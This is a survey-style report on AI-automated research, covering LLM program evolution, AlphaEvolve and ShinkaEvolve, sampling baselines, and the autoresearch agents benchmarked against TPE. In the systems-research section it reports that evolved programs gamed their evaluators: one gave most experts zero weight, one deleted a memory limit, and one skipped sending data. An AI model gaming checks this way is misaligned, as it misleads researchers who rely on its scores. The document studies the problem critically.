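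Among optimizers found by search, Lion clearly succeeded where VeLO did not, and finding it took a small fraction of the computation. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, credits Lion's compact, readable form with making it easier to analyze and compare. Researchers could remove Lion's useless parts, see its resemblance to signSGD, and predict when it would fail, none of which they could do with VeLO's network of learned weights.

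### Language models as optimizer designers

By 2026, language models could write new optimizers, with Muon already in their training data or in the code they were given. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes an agent that changed one part of Muon at a time and improved on it by about 5%, and on AdamW by about 8%. The gain over Muon was larger than Muon's own lead over AdamW in the same experiment. But it comes from a single case study, and the paper leaves open which parts of the method, if any, are new. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents combined published Muon variants to beat the human record on the speedrun's optimizer track by 2%. Neither result is yet a new optimizer that beats a well-tuned Muon across several model sizes, the standard Wen and colleagues applied to human inventions.

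In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) present OPAL, a system that puts a language-model agent (Claude Opus 5.5) in charge of a single training run. The agent monitors the loss and gradients and rewrites the optimizer's code during training. It keeps nothing from one run to the next, so it does not produce a general rule like Lion or Muon.

Bai and colleagues tested OPAL in settings where nobody had tuned a recipe. They trained the speedrun's small language model on Chinese, Thai and Kyrgyz text, and on English with a quarter of the usual batch size. OPAL started from a tuned Muon recipe and matched or beat the best of five speedrun leaderboard recipes, one of which was that Muon recipe. It also improved two image generators. On one, which normally trains with a variant of Muon, it lowered the error score from 3.39 to 3.19.

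In a test on Amharic text, the standard recipe reached 83.48 bits per sentence, where lower is better, and the OPAL agent reached 81.11 in one run. Tuning the standard recipe's learning rate over several runs gave 80.89, slightly better than OPAL. Starting OPAL from this tuned recipe gave 80.73. OPAL therefore improved the untuned recipe by 2.37 bits but the tuned one by only 0.16, so most of its first gain was probably equivalent to finding a better learning rate.

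## Language models that evolve programs, 2023 to early 2026

AutoML-Zero and the search behind Lion altered programs at random, and most of the alterations were useless. In *program evolution*, a language model writes the altered programs instead. The model has learned from a large amount of human code, so it tends to try what a programmer might try, such as sorting the items first or replacing a slow loop with a matrix operation. A random search would need many lucky edits in a row to produce either change.

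Success is harder to interpret when a language model proposes the programs, because the model has learned human concepts. A good program might come mainly from the search or mainly from something in the model's training text. Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, describe the model as confining the search to programs it rates as plausible. A program sampled from that set is much more likely to be good than one sampled from AutoML-Zero's search space, but the search rarely samples programs outside the set.

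### How FunSearch works

FunSearch was the first of these systems to become widely known. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Their best-known test was the cap set problem. In n dimensions, the points are all the lists of n digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three in a line, and the problem is to find the largest one. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points. In eight dimensions, there are 6,561 points and far too many collections to check.

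The researchers wrote an evaluator, which measures the size of a cap set, and a skeleton, which builds one. The skeleton gives every point a priority, then adds points from the highest priority to the lowest, skipping any that would complete a line. FunSearch evolves only the function that sets the priorities. It begins with one that treats all points alike and repeats four steps:

1. A database stores every working program so far, divided into separate populations called islands. FunSearch picks an island at random and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
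2. It puts both into a prompt, the worse one labelled version 0 and the better one version 1, followed by the empty heading of a version 2.
3. The language model fills in version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it. FunSearch discards programs that crash or take too long, and adds the rest to the island.

Every four hours, FunSearch also empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one from the best program on a surviving island. The islands keep one early success from taking over the whole search, and the resets limit the time spent on populations that have stopped improving.

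The model was fast but not the best available, and the results took on the order of a million samples. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model used little knowledge of the problem. They regard it as a source of varied, valid code that occasionally contains an interesting idea, which the evaluator then selects.

### Four runs in 140

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496, but only four of 140 runs succeeded. *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a survey by Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), treats this low success rate as a reproducibility problem. The rate hardly matters for the mathematics, since anyone can check the 512 points. But the search took an average of 35 runs per success, and a single run is weak evidence of how good a search method is.

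A related result, more interesting for the question of insight, concerns how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions. This growth is measured by a constant whose exact value is unknown, and FunSearch raised its proven lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it handled the twelve coordinates in four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within any group left the solution unchanged. They restricted the search to solutions with this kind of symmetry. The smaller search space let FunSearch work in up to 24 dimensions and raise the bound to 2.2202.

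The first search therefore gained 0.0004, and the change of formulation led to another 0.0018. People made the change, but they got the idea from the search's output, which was possible because the output was a few lines of readable code. A person would have had little chance of seeing a pattern in the final construction itself, which contains 237,984 lists of digits. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute the code's readability to the preference for short programs and the model's tendency to write code the way people do.

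### AlphaEvolve in Google's own systems

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a successor that can edit whole codebases instead of one function. The user provides a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator. A fast Gemini model generates most of the variety in suggested changes, and a stronger one provides more considered suggestions. The database keeps good programs of different kinds as well as the best overall.

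Google has used several of the results. A new scheduling rule for its data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The operation must have taken roughly 5% of training time, so no improvement to it could have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve sped up one implementation of attention by as much as 32.5%, in a part of the code that engineers rarely touch because compilers already optimize it.

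These gains are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but they are clearly refinements, because the algorithms compute the same thing as before, only faster. In mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 open problems and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, where the best method since 1969 had needed 49.

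A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's cache, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers.

It is less clear how much human work went into each problem. Google DeepMind says it could set up most of the mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, describes many months of effort to work out which goals, constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions. Both can be true, because someone may write a first evaluator in an afternoon and discover its flaws only from the results. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev,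 Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and found that a good formulation, or a hint about a relevant theorem, could determine whether it improved a bound or got stuck.

### ShinkaEvolve and an "AlphaGo moment"

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so other groups built their own versions. Robert Lange and two colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI designed ShinkaEvolve (2025) to need few samples. It rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones, favours parent programs with few offspring, and periodically asks a model to summarize what has worked. On one circle-packing problem, it matched the best known result with 150 programs for about $12.

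ShinkaEvolve's main result in machine learning concerned *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each piece of text to a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Training tends to overuse some experts and neglect others, so researchers add a penalty for uneven loads. ShinkaEvolve kept the standard penalty and added a second term for experts that receive almost no text. This was a sensible fix for a known weakness, and people had chosen the problem, the starting formula and the test.

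In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), Yixiu Liu and colleagues compared their system, ASI-Arch, to AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 with moves that surprised experts. ASI-Arch used language models to propose, code, test and analyse new forms of linear attention, a substitute for the transformer's attention that takes less compute. It ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 GPU-hours and produced 106 architectures that Liu and colleagues called state of the art.

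The comparison with AlphaGo is hard to defend. The gains over hand-designed linear attention were small, and the models had at most a few hundred million parameters. Many improvements found at that scale fail to transfer to larger models. Each design's score also depended partly on a language model's rating of it.

Liu and colleagues also presented a scaling law for discovery, in which the number of winning architectures rose linearly with the computation spent. Independent random draws would also produce a linear rise, because if every trial has the same 6% chance of beating a fixed baseline, the number of winners grows in proportion to the number of trials. This holds even if the best design stops improving early. A rising success rate would be evidence that the system was learning, as would a best design that beat what the same model could produce by plain sampling.

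### Sampling without evolution

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran that kind of control on program evolution in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. The test was not hostile, since Risi works at Sakana AI and Lange helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs.

They compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. *Independent sampling* sends the same prompt to a language model up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program. *Sequential sampling* generates 20 programs, shows the model three of those that ran successfully, asks for 20 more, and starts over after ten rounds. It picks the three at random, so higher-scoring programs are no more likely to be chosen.

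Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. All methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained very little expert knowledge. For ShinkaEvolve, $20 was enough for 500 to 800 generations. The arrows show whether a higher or lower number is better.

| Problem | Best before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
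|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap ↓ | 0.3809 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
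| Ratio of distances, 16 points ↓ | 12.890 | 12.88927 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions ↑ | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing ↑ | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four problems, though AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. Both simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten hours for ShinkaEvolve, because they can test many programs at once.

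Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so some of these differences may be luck. But they found similar results on other tasks. With 50 programs per method, both kinds of sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems. In ten Kaggle machine learning competitions, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six, while independent sampling did so on only two. Programs for Kaggle almost never ran at the first attempt, so both sampling methods needed an extra step in which the model repaired its own errors. Feedback clearly helped there, even though selecting programs by score did not seem to.

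Random sampling did badly in AutoML-Zero, but it competes with evolution when a language model writes the programs, because the model can already write an optimizer or code that packs circles. At least with small budgets, most of these systems' performance therefore seems to come from the model rather than from the evolutionary search.

The kissing number problem shows the limits of this. The goal is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size. With little expert knowledge in the prompt, none of the three methods passed 438, far below the 592 that mathematicians had already reached. More samples of the same kind would probably not have closed such a large gap.

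There is also some evidence that the design of the evolutionary system matters. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a system that beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, on six of nine problems with equal budgets. But beating ShinkaEvolve is no longer enough to show that a system beats plain sampling. Gideoni and colleagues expect their result to hold for larger budgets, and point to work by George Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple method competed with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, at hundreds of dollars per experiment. Neither study comes close to FunSearch's million samples, which give selection more time to have an effect.

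### A better formulation, and better hints

All three methods reached the same answer on two of the nine problems. Gideoni and colleagues suspected that the formulation was limiting the results, and tested this on the uncertainty inequality. This problem concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. For a certain class of functions, both stay nonnegative beyond some distance from zero. The product of the two smallest such distances can't fall below some constant, so every function in the class gives an upper limit on that constant.

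Mathematicians had built an example that gave 0.3523 by combining the first four members of a standard family of curves and tuning how much of each to use. AlphaEvolve and the other three methods tuned the same four curves and reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight curves and rescaled the formulas so that rounding errors would not overwhelm the calculation. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both kinds of sampling reached 0.3482.

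The new formulation improved the result about twenty times as much as searching within the old one had. More trials in the old space would not have helped, because every method had already found the best solution there. Yet going from four curves to eight is only a tweak in Boden's sense, like adding a sixth learning rate. A language model could easily have suggested it, but the systems didn't find it because the evaluator accepted only four curves.

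Hints in the prompt may also have helped. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best known result, suggests larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and names a suitable optimization library. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that just described the task. This difference could be due to chance, since four successes in six runs would be split this way one time in five even if the prompt had no effect.

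In a second test, both simple methods did worse with the same expert prompt than with no hints, which supports the idea that hints matter but not that they always help. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that the prompt's designers wrote it to correct mistakes typical of ShinkaEvolve. If so, the published system includes the results of an earlier manual search that its sample count leaves out.

### When the evaluator is noisy

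Gideoni and colleagues also used the search methods to design *agent scaffolds* for the AIME, a mathematics competition. An agent scaffold is a program that calls a language model several times to answer one question, for example by asking for a solution and then a critique. They scored each candidate scaffold on the 30 questions from 2024, asking each question three times, and tested the highest-scoring one on the questions from 2025.

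Every scaffold found by search lost more than ten percentage points between the two years. A simple hand-designed scaffold, which asks the question five or ten times and takes the most common answer, lost only about five and outscored all of them on the 2025 test. The new questions were probably harder, but that doesn't explain why the searched scaffolds lost twice as much.

The likely reason is that the searches selected scaffolds that had scored well by luck. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to half a point would take more than 60 repeats of each question, which implies a standard deviation of at least two points with three repeats. If scores are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would then appear about five points better than it is. When the researchers rescored the winners with ten repeats, the winners'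 advantage on the 2024 questions shrank, and ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling.

Retesting the top fifth of candidates more thoroughly fixed much of the problem. Independent sampling then found a scaffold that did about as well as the vote over ten answers. A better evaluator improved the result where a more elaborate proposer had not, but only enough to match a method that can be described in one line.

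### Starting points and loopholes in systems research

Computer systems research, which tries to make databases, networks and data centres run faster, suits program evolution well because a simulator can score each idea using few resources. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 30 doctoral students in the field, who spent about 40% of their time designing and evaluating solutions. Cheng and colleagues argue that AI can take over these two stages, while people continue to choose problems, build the simulators and write the papers.

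In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), the same group tested three open systems on ten research problems. Each run had 100 iterations and usually cost less than $30, not counting the hours or days researchers spent on set-up. Many of the results beat published human designs, but none did on the problem of sending data between clouds cheaply.

One problem was to spread the experts of a mixture-of-experts model in use over several GPUs. The open-source method sorts the experts by load and gives each in turn to the least busy GPU. ShinkaEvolve produced a program that assigns them in a zigzag instead. With two GPUs and loads of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first GPU gets 4, the second gets 3 and then 2, and the first gets 1, so each carries 5. The program does not have to compare GPUs, so it can make all the assignments at once. The program balanced the load as well as an unpublished method from a leading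 AI laboratory and ran 13 times as fast.

Cheng and colleagues also found techniques from distant fields in the evolved programs. One program decided how many copies of each expert to make by using Hamilton's method, which was devised in the eighteenth century to divide seats in the US Congress among the states. Another ordered database transactions with a voting rule. This is the best argument for the language model as a store of concepts, since few systems researchers know the literature on apportionment. But in the group's study of hints on the expert-copying problem, progress had stopped after 12 iterations, and the model arrived at Hamilton's method after the researchers suggested proportional allocation. The hint made a method already in the model's training data likely enough to appear.

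Hints could also do harm. In a transaction-scheduling task, a hint to group transactions into batches led the search to worse designs. Without it, the search found a policy that was 30% faster. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting without hints and adding them once progress stops.

The best starting program also depended on the task. In reordering a table so that a language model can process it faster, starting from a very simple program produced no useful result, while starting from the best published one led to a threefold speedup. In renting cheap but unreliable cloud computers, the search did better from a simple policy than from the best published one, which kept the search too close to that published policy. Starting from several different programs at once raised the best score on the table task from 0.74 to 0.78.

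The searches also produced programs that exploited gaps in the evaluators. One program balanced the load between GPUs very well by giving 97% of the experts no weight. Another deleted the variable that held a GPU's memory limit, caught the resulting error, and ran without a limit. A third cut the cost of sending data by 90% by not sending some of it. The researchers had to notice each gap and tighten the rules. Allowing only small edits to marked parts of the code reduced the problem but also limited how far a program could depart from its parent.

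### Evolving strategies as well as code

A database of programs and scores records little about why a program works. Two programs can look different but use the same idea, and a promising idea can score badly because of a bug. Some researchers therefore evolve written ideas alongside the code. Evolution of Heuristics (Fei Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this and found better bin-packing rules than FunSearch with far fewer model calls.

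Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) went further in *SEAEVO*. Before writing a program, the model diagnoses the parent program's weakness and states a strategy in words. The system groups all strategies into five families. It shows the model one strategy from the parent's family and one from another, with their scores but without their code, so the model has to work from the idea. Every ten generations, a model reviews the whole collection and lists which families are still improving, have stalled, or have not been tried properly.

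Adding this layer to existing systems improved results on four of the systems problems by 20.6% on average. The underlying systems stayed the same, so this is reasonably good evidence that the written strategies helped, though the main comparisons did not include plain sampling.

Leleu and colleagues asked what such a layer learns. They had a model label the concepts in each program, compared the concepts common in good programs with those common in bad ones, and used the comparison to choose parents. Across 60 runs, this worked better than choosing parents by score. Successful and unsuccessful runs identified much the same useful concepts, but the successful ones produced more information about which concepts to avoid. The model starts with many plausible ideas that don't suit the problem, and much of the search consists of ruling them out.

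### Who writes the formulation

By early 2026, language models could write every piece of a formulation, at least in form. Google publishes instructions that let a coding assistant design, run and monitor AlphaEvolve experiments. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* gives examples in which the user just asks the assistant to optimize some code. The instructions work only for Python, and Google has tested them only for evolving one part of a program at a time.

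Writing a correct formulation is harder. Peran and colleagues describe tests in which models turn a business problem stated in words into a mathematical one for a standard solver. On a set of retail problems with hand-checked answers, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote formulations that the solver could run 91.1% of the time but that were correct only 0.5% of the time. For Claude Opus, the figures were 72.1% and 22.6%. The most common mistake was a missing or wrong constraint, which also let the load-balancing program ignore 97% of the experts. An automatic check that changes the numbers in a constraint to see whether the answer changes raised Claude Opus's accuracy to 31.1%.

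Those models are now old, and current ones would surely do better. The test is also narrower than the question, since the model only has to translate a problem that someone has already chosen. But replacing four curves with eight requires doubting whether the given problem is the right one to solve.

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to evolve a program that searches for ways to multiply matrices, instead of asking it for a method directly. Over 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve changed the program's optimizer, starting weights and loss function, keeping the changes that led to better results. Because the loss function is the objective of the program's search, AlphaEvolve rewrote part of the problem's formulation.

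This was safe because the outer test was fixed and exact. A method for multiplying matrices either works or doesn't, regardless of how the search found it. The same is true of the uncertainty inequality, where any valid function gives a valid limit, so a system could choose its own curves. In machine learning, the equivalent outer test is a full-scale training run. A search could rewrite its own proxy tasks in the same way, but full-scale runs take so much compute that it could check very few of the revisions.

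## Agents that run hundreds of training experiments, 2026

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now works independently, released autoresearch. This program lets a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, work without supervision to try to improve the training of a small language model. Most of the systems in the previous section evolved programs for mathematics or running computers efficiently. Autoresearch applies a similar idea to machine learning research, and within weeks other researchers had compared it with older search methods.

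### How autoresearch works

The program has three files, according to SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers. The first prepares the training text and measures the validation loss, and the agent cannot change it. The second, the only file the agent edits, contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop in about 630 lines of Python. The third contains plain-English instructions on what the agent may try and when to keep a change.

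The agent edits the training file, trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU, and reads the validation loss. If the loss has fallen, it keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries another. This allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred overnight.

As in the search that found Primer, a fixed training time allows a fair comparison between fast and slow designs, but it also makes the results depend on the hardware. When SkyPilot ran the loop on two types of GPU, the faster type completed about 9% more steps with identical settings, which lowered the loss by about 0.005 bits per byte.

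The search space is very large because it includes every training script that runs within the limits. Karpathy fixed the rest of the problem: the data, the score and the five-minute limit on each training run.

Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that critics said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the older field of automated machine learning that includes architecture search. Karpathy replied that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison" because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has internet access.

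### What the agent found in 700 experiments

Karpathy got his best-known result by running a private version of the loop for two days on *nanochat*, his codebase for training small language models. The agent tried about 700 changes on a 12-layer model and found about 20 that lowered the validation loss. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the gains added up when Karpathy combined the changes, and they carried over to a larger model.

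That larger model has 24 layers and roughly eight times as many parameters, since nanochat widens its models in proportion to their depth. The codebase has a public leaderboard for how long eight GPUs take to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The agent's changes cut this time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

The evidence for transfer is good. In nanochat's *Leaderboard*, five runs of the new recipe averaged 0.2690 on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. Seven runs of the old recipe had averaged 0.2571, and three of them fell short of GPT-2's 0.2565. The new models also reached a slightly lower validation loss than the old ones, despite training on about 8% less text per parameter.

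Results from the five-minute runs alone are less reliable, because an agent that keeps every change that lowers the loss also keeps some that did so by chance. When Karpathy's agent retried the findings of an earlier overnight session, two of them no longer helped. These were a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training and a particular random seed, whose earlier benefit could only have been luck.

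The changes Karpathy described publicly were mostly tuning. The agent adjusted the constants that control AdamW's running averages, the weight decay schedule, the size of the model's initial weights, and how many earlier tokens some attention layers can use.

Two others repaired oversights. gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* describes one of them. Attention compares queries with keys and uses an exponential function to turn the resulting scores into weights. Nanochat first rescales all queries and keys to a standard length, which keeps training stable but limits how far apart the scores can be. Karpathy had left out the multiplier that compensates for this, so the model spread its attention too widely. For example, scores of 1 and 0 give two positions weights of 73% and 27%, and doubling the scores changes the weights to 88% and 12%. The other repair added regularization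 to the value embeddings, a group of parameters that Karpathy had left unregularized.

He named no new mechanism from this first round. On Hacker News that month, he said the loop seemed to default to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning" without more specific instructions, and that he had briefly considered calling it "autotune".

By then he had run a second round, after telling the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, the project behind the NanoGPT speedrun. This time the agent also wrote new parts for the model, and some of them helped. One was a "smear gate", which mixes a little of each token's representation into the next. Another was a "backout" connection, which lets the model subtract a middle layer's output before making its prediction. Both were new to nanochat, but people had already developed them for the speedrun. Training time fell to 1.65 hours.

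### The rest of the leaderboard

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recommends using public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun to compare agents' contributions with human progress. Nanochat's leaderboard allows one small such comparison.

| Change, 2026 | Source of the change | Hours to GPT-2 level | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, January | Karpathy | 3.04 | |
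| 8-bit arithmetic, February | Karpathy | 2.91 | 4% |
| Larger batches, February | Karpathy | 2.76 | 5% |
| Different training text, March | A contributor and Karpathy | 2.02 | 27% |
| About 20 changes, March | Agent | 1.80 | 11% |
| Tuning and borrowed mechanisms, March | Agent, told where to look | 1.65 | 8% |

The agent's first round saved more time than either of Karpathy's February changes, even though he had already spent a long time tuning the code. However, the largest gain came from replacing the training text, and autoresearch's public version does not allow that change because the agent cannot edit the file that prepares the data. Finding the better text also took trial and error rather than deep theory. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success before a contributor discovered that NVIDIA's ClimbMix worked.

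Karpathy arrived at the larger batches differently. He noticed that the batch size he had tuned on the 12-layer model was too small for a 26-layer one, so he added a rule that calculates a suitable batch size for any depth. If the rule works at depths that nobody has tuned, it is an insight by the definition used here, though a modest one. A loop that tests only 12-layer models doesn't reward finding such a rule.

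### A comparison with classical tuning

Measuring what an agent adds requires comparing it with another method that has the same starting point. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% improvement in one of the company's models after 37 overnight experiments, but perhaps any tuning method would have found the same gain.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, ran the missing control experiment. They gave each of nine methods 24 hours of training time on autoresearch's task, in five-minute runs, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. All methods started from Karpathy's default settings, which score about 0.991 bits per byte.

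The classical methods needed a fixed search space, so a program collected every setting that Karpathy had written as a named constant in the training file. It found fourteen, including the model's depth and width, the batch size, four learning rates, weight decay and the pattern of attention windows. Ferreira and colleagues chose the range of each setting by hand.

The most successful classical method was TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator. It divides past trials into good and bad, estimates how common each value is in each group, and proposes values that are much more common in the good group. Another method, CMA-ES, draws candidates from a normal distribution centered on its current best guess. It then uses their scores to move the distribution toward the better candidates and stretch it in the directions that led to improvement.

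Some agents could only choose values for the fourteen settings, while others could rewrite the whole file. The nine-method comparison used Qwen3.5-27B, a medium-sized open model, and further runs used the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the average best score across the three runs, and lower is better.

| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte | Standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
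|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, Qwen 27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | All the code | 0.9826 | 0.0004 | 3% |
| Agent, Qwen 27B | All the code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent, Opus 4.6 | All the code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
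| Hybrid, Qwen 27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| Hybrid, Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |

The best agent and TPE effectively tied. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even the best agent falls short of TPE, but a difference of 0.0002 is far too small to show that, given how much the runs varied. Although the agent could change anything in the file, it had no measurable advantage over TPE, an algorithm from 2011 that adjusted fourteen numbers and categories.

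Equal scores do not prove that the agent was only tuning, since it might have found useful new mechanisms and tuned them badly. But the hybrid reached 0.9739 by changing only the fourteen settings, so the small space contained better solutions than the agent found in the large one. At this scale and starting point, good tuning was enough to explain all of the agent's gain.

TPE improved on the default by 0.0142, while random search improved on it by only 0.0037. More than half of random search's 568 trials ran out of memory, but they failed within seconds, so it still completed about 250 valid trials, compared with about 280 for TPE. The difference must therefore come mostly from TPE learning from earlier trials. There was much less to learn in the architecture spaces of 2018, where nearly every candidate worked.

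The agent restricted to the fourteen settings did worse than random search, for almost the opposite reason. In the bell-curve model's terms, its candidates had too little spread. Its average step between trials was about a seventh the size of TPE's, and it stayed close to the default for its 24 hours. Because it changed the settings so little, it rarely ran out of memory.

### Combining the two

The hybrid, which Ferreira and colleagues call Centaur, uses CMA-ES alone for most trials. In about 30% of trials, it shows a language model the settings CMA-ES proposed, the current shape of the cloud and some earlier results, and the model may substitute its own proposal. CMA-ES learns from all the scores, including those of the model's proposals.

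In one trial, CMA-ES proposed 61 text sequences per step on the GPU and a total batch size of 133,143 tokens. The language model changed these to 64 and 131,072, both powers of two, which suit the way GPUs divide up work. It also chose short attention windows, which save memory. These changes gave the best score so far in that run. CMA-ES has no built-in information about GPUs or transformers and bases its proposals only on the scores.

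This looks like a useful division of labour, but it is less clear how much understanding it requires. The hybrid reached 0.9744 with a 0.8-billion-parameter model making 10% of the proposals, almost as good as with Opus. When the 27-billion-parameter model made 80% of the proposals, the score worsened to 0.9902. These variants had only two runs each. An occasional departure from the classical search may help even when a weak model suggests it.

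The comparison is also limited because it covers one small task and the agents had no access to papers or the internet, which Karpathy had counted among his system's advantages. The training file already contained the results of years of work by many people, including the Muon optimizer. Karpathy had turned settings he expected to matter into named constants, so TPE also benefited from his knowledge.

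SkyPilot's experiment with 16 GPUs produced a similar kind of gain. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, completed about 700 valid experiments in eight hours and lowered the loss from 1.003 to 0.974. About three quarters of the improvement came in the first phase, when the agent tuned the batch size, learning rates and similar settings. In the next phase, which SkyPilot calls "architecture discovery", the agent found that a wider model works better, but width is one of the fourteen settings that TPE could adjust.

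Nobody had told the agent in this run that its 16 GPUs differed in speed, but it noticed that identical settings scored better on some of them. It attributed this to the extra training steps a faster GPU completes in five minutes. It then began to screen ideas on the slower GPUs and retest the best on the faster ones. The retests ruled out some ideas that had only looked good on the slower GPUs, such as a learning-rate setting that sometimes won there but consistently lost on the faster ones.

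The agent had changed the evaluator, which is part of the formulation, and correctly explained why. The method was familiar, since researchers have long screened candidates with small tests before larger ones. But the change shows that an agent can do more than adjust numbers inside a procedure someone else designed.

### Ten thousand experiments on dashcam video

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analyses 10,469 experiments that two agents, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran over 27 days. The task was to recognize collisions in dashcam videos. Each candidate model combined a pretrained "backbone", which turns video frames into numbers, with a smaller network that analyses how those numbers change over time.

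Li grouped the experiments by backbone and type of smaller network. Differences between groups accounted for 94% of the variance in the scores, and differences within groups, which came from hyperparameters and chance, accounted for 6%. Li concludes from this that the agents were doing genuine architecture search.

The calculation measures how much the options differ in quality, not how anyone chose between them. If half the candidates use a backbone that scores about 0.9 and half use one that scores about 0.55, nearly all the variance will lie between the two groups, even if someone picked every candidate at random.

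In Li's second test, on another set of collision videos, architecture accounted for 75% of the variance, which Li presents as confirmation. But the 31 experiments in that test were drawn at random, with no agent choosing them. The statistic can be high even under random sampling, so a high value cannot show that agents do research.

The 94% also depends on how many experiments each group contains, and it fell to 50% when Li took ten from each. Most of the effect comes from the choice of backbone. Among experiments with the winning backbone, V-JEPA 2, the type of smaller network explained 3.5% of the variance. V-JEPA 2 was a natural choice for this task because it was trained on video, while the alternatives were trained on still images. It was also one of six backbones in the defined search space, so a random search would try it about once in every six draws. By this report's definition,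 choosing from a fixed list of categories is still hyperparameter optimization.

A comparison with random search seems more relevant. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985 and random search's was 0.965. However, Li started counting the agents' experiments only after the last of four software bugs had been fixed. By then the agents had run more than 7,000 experiments and had moved heavily towards V-JEPA 2, while random search started from nothing. Both scores are also higher than 0.9245, which the paper gives as the best result of the entire campaign, so it is hard to know what the comparison measures.

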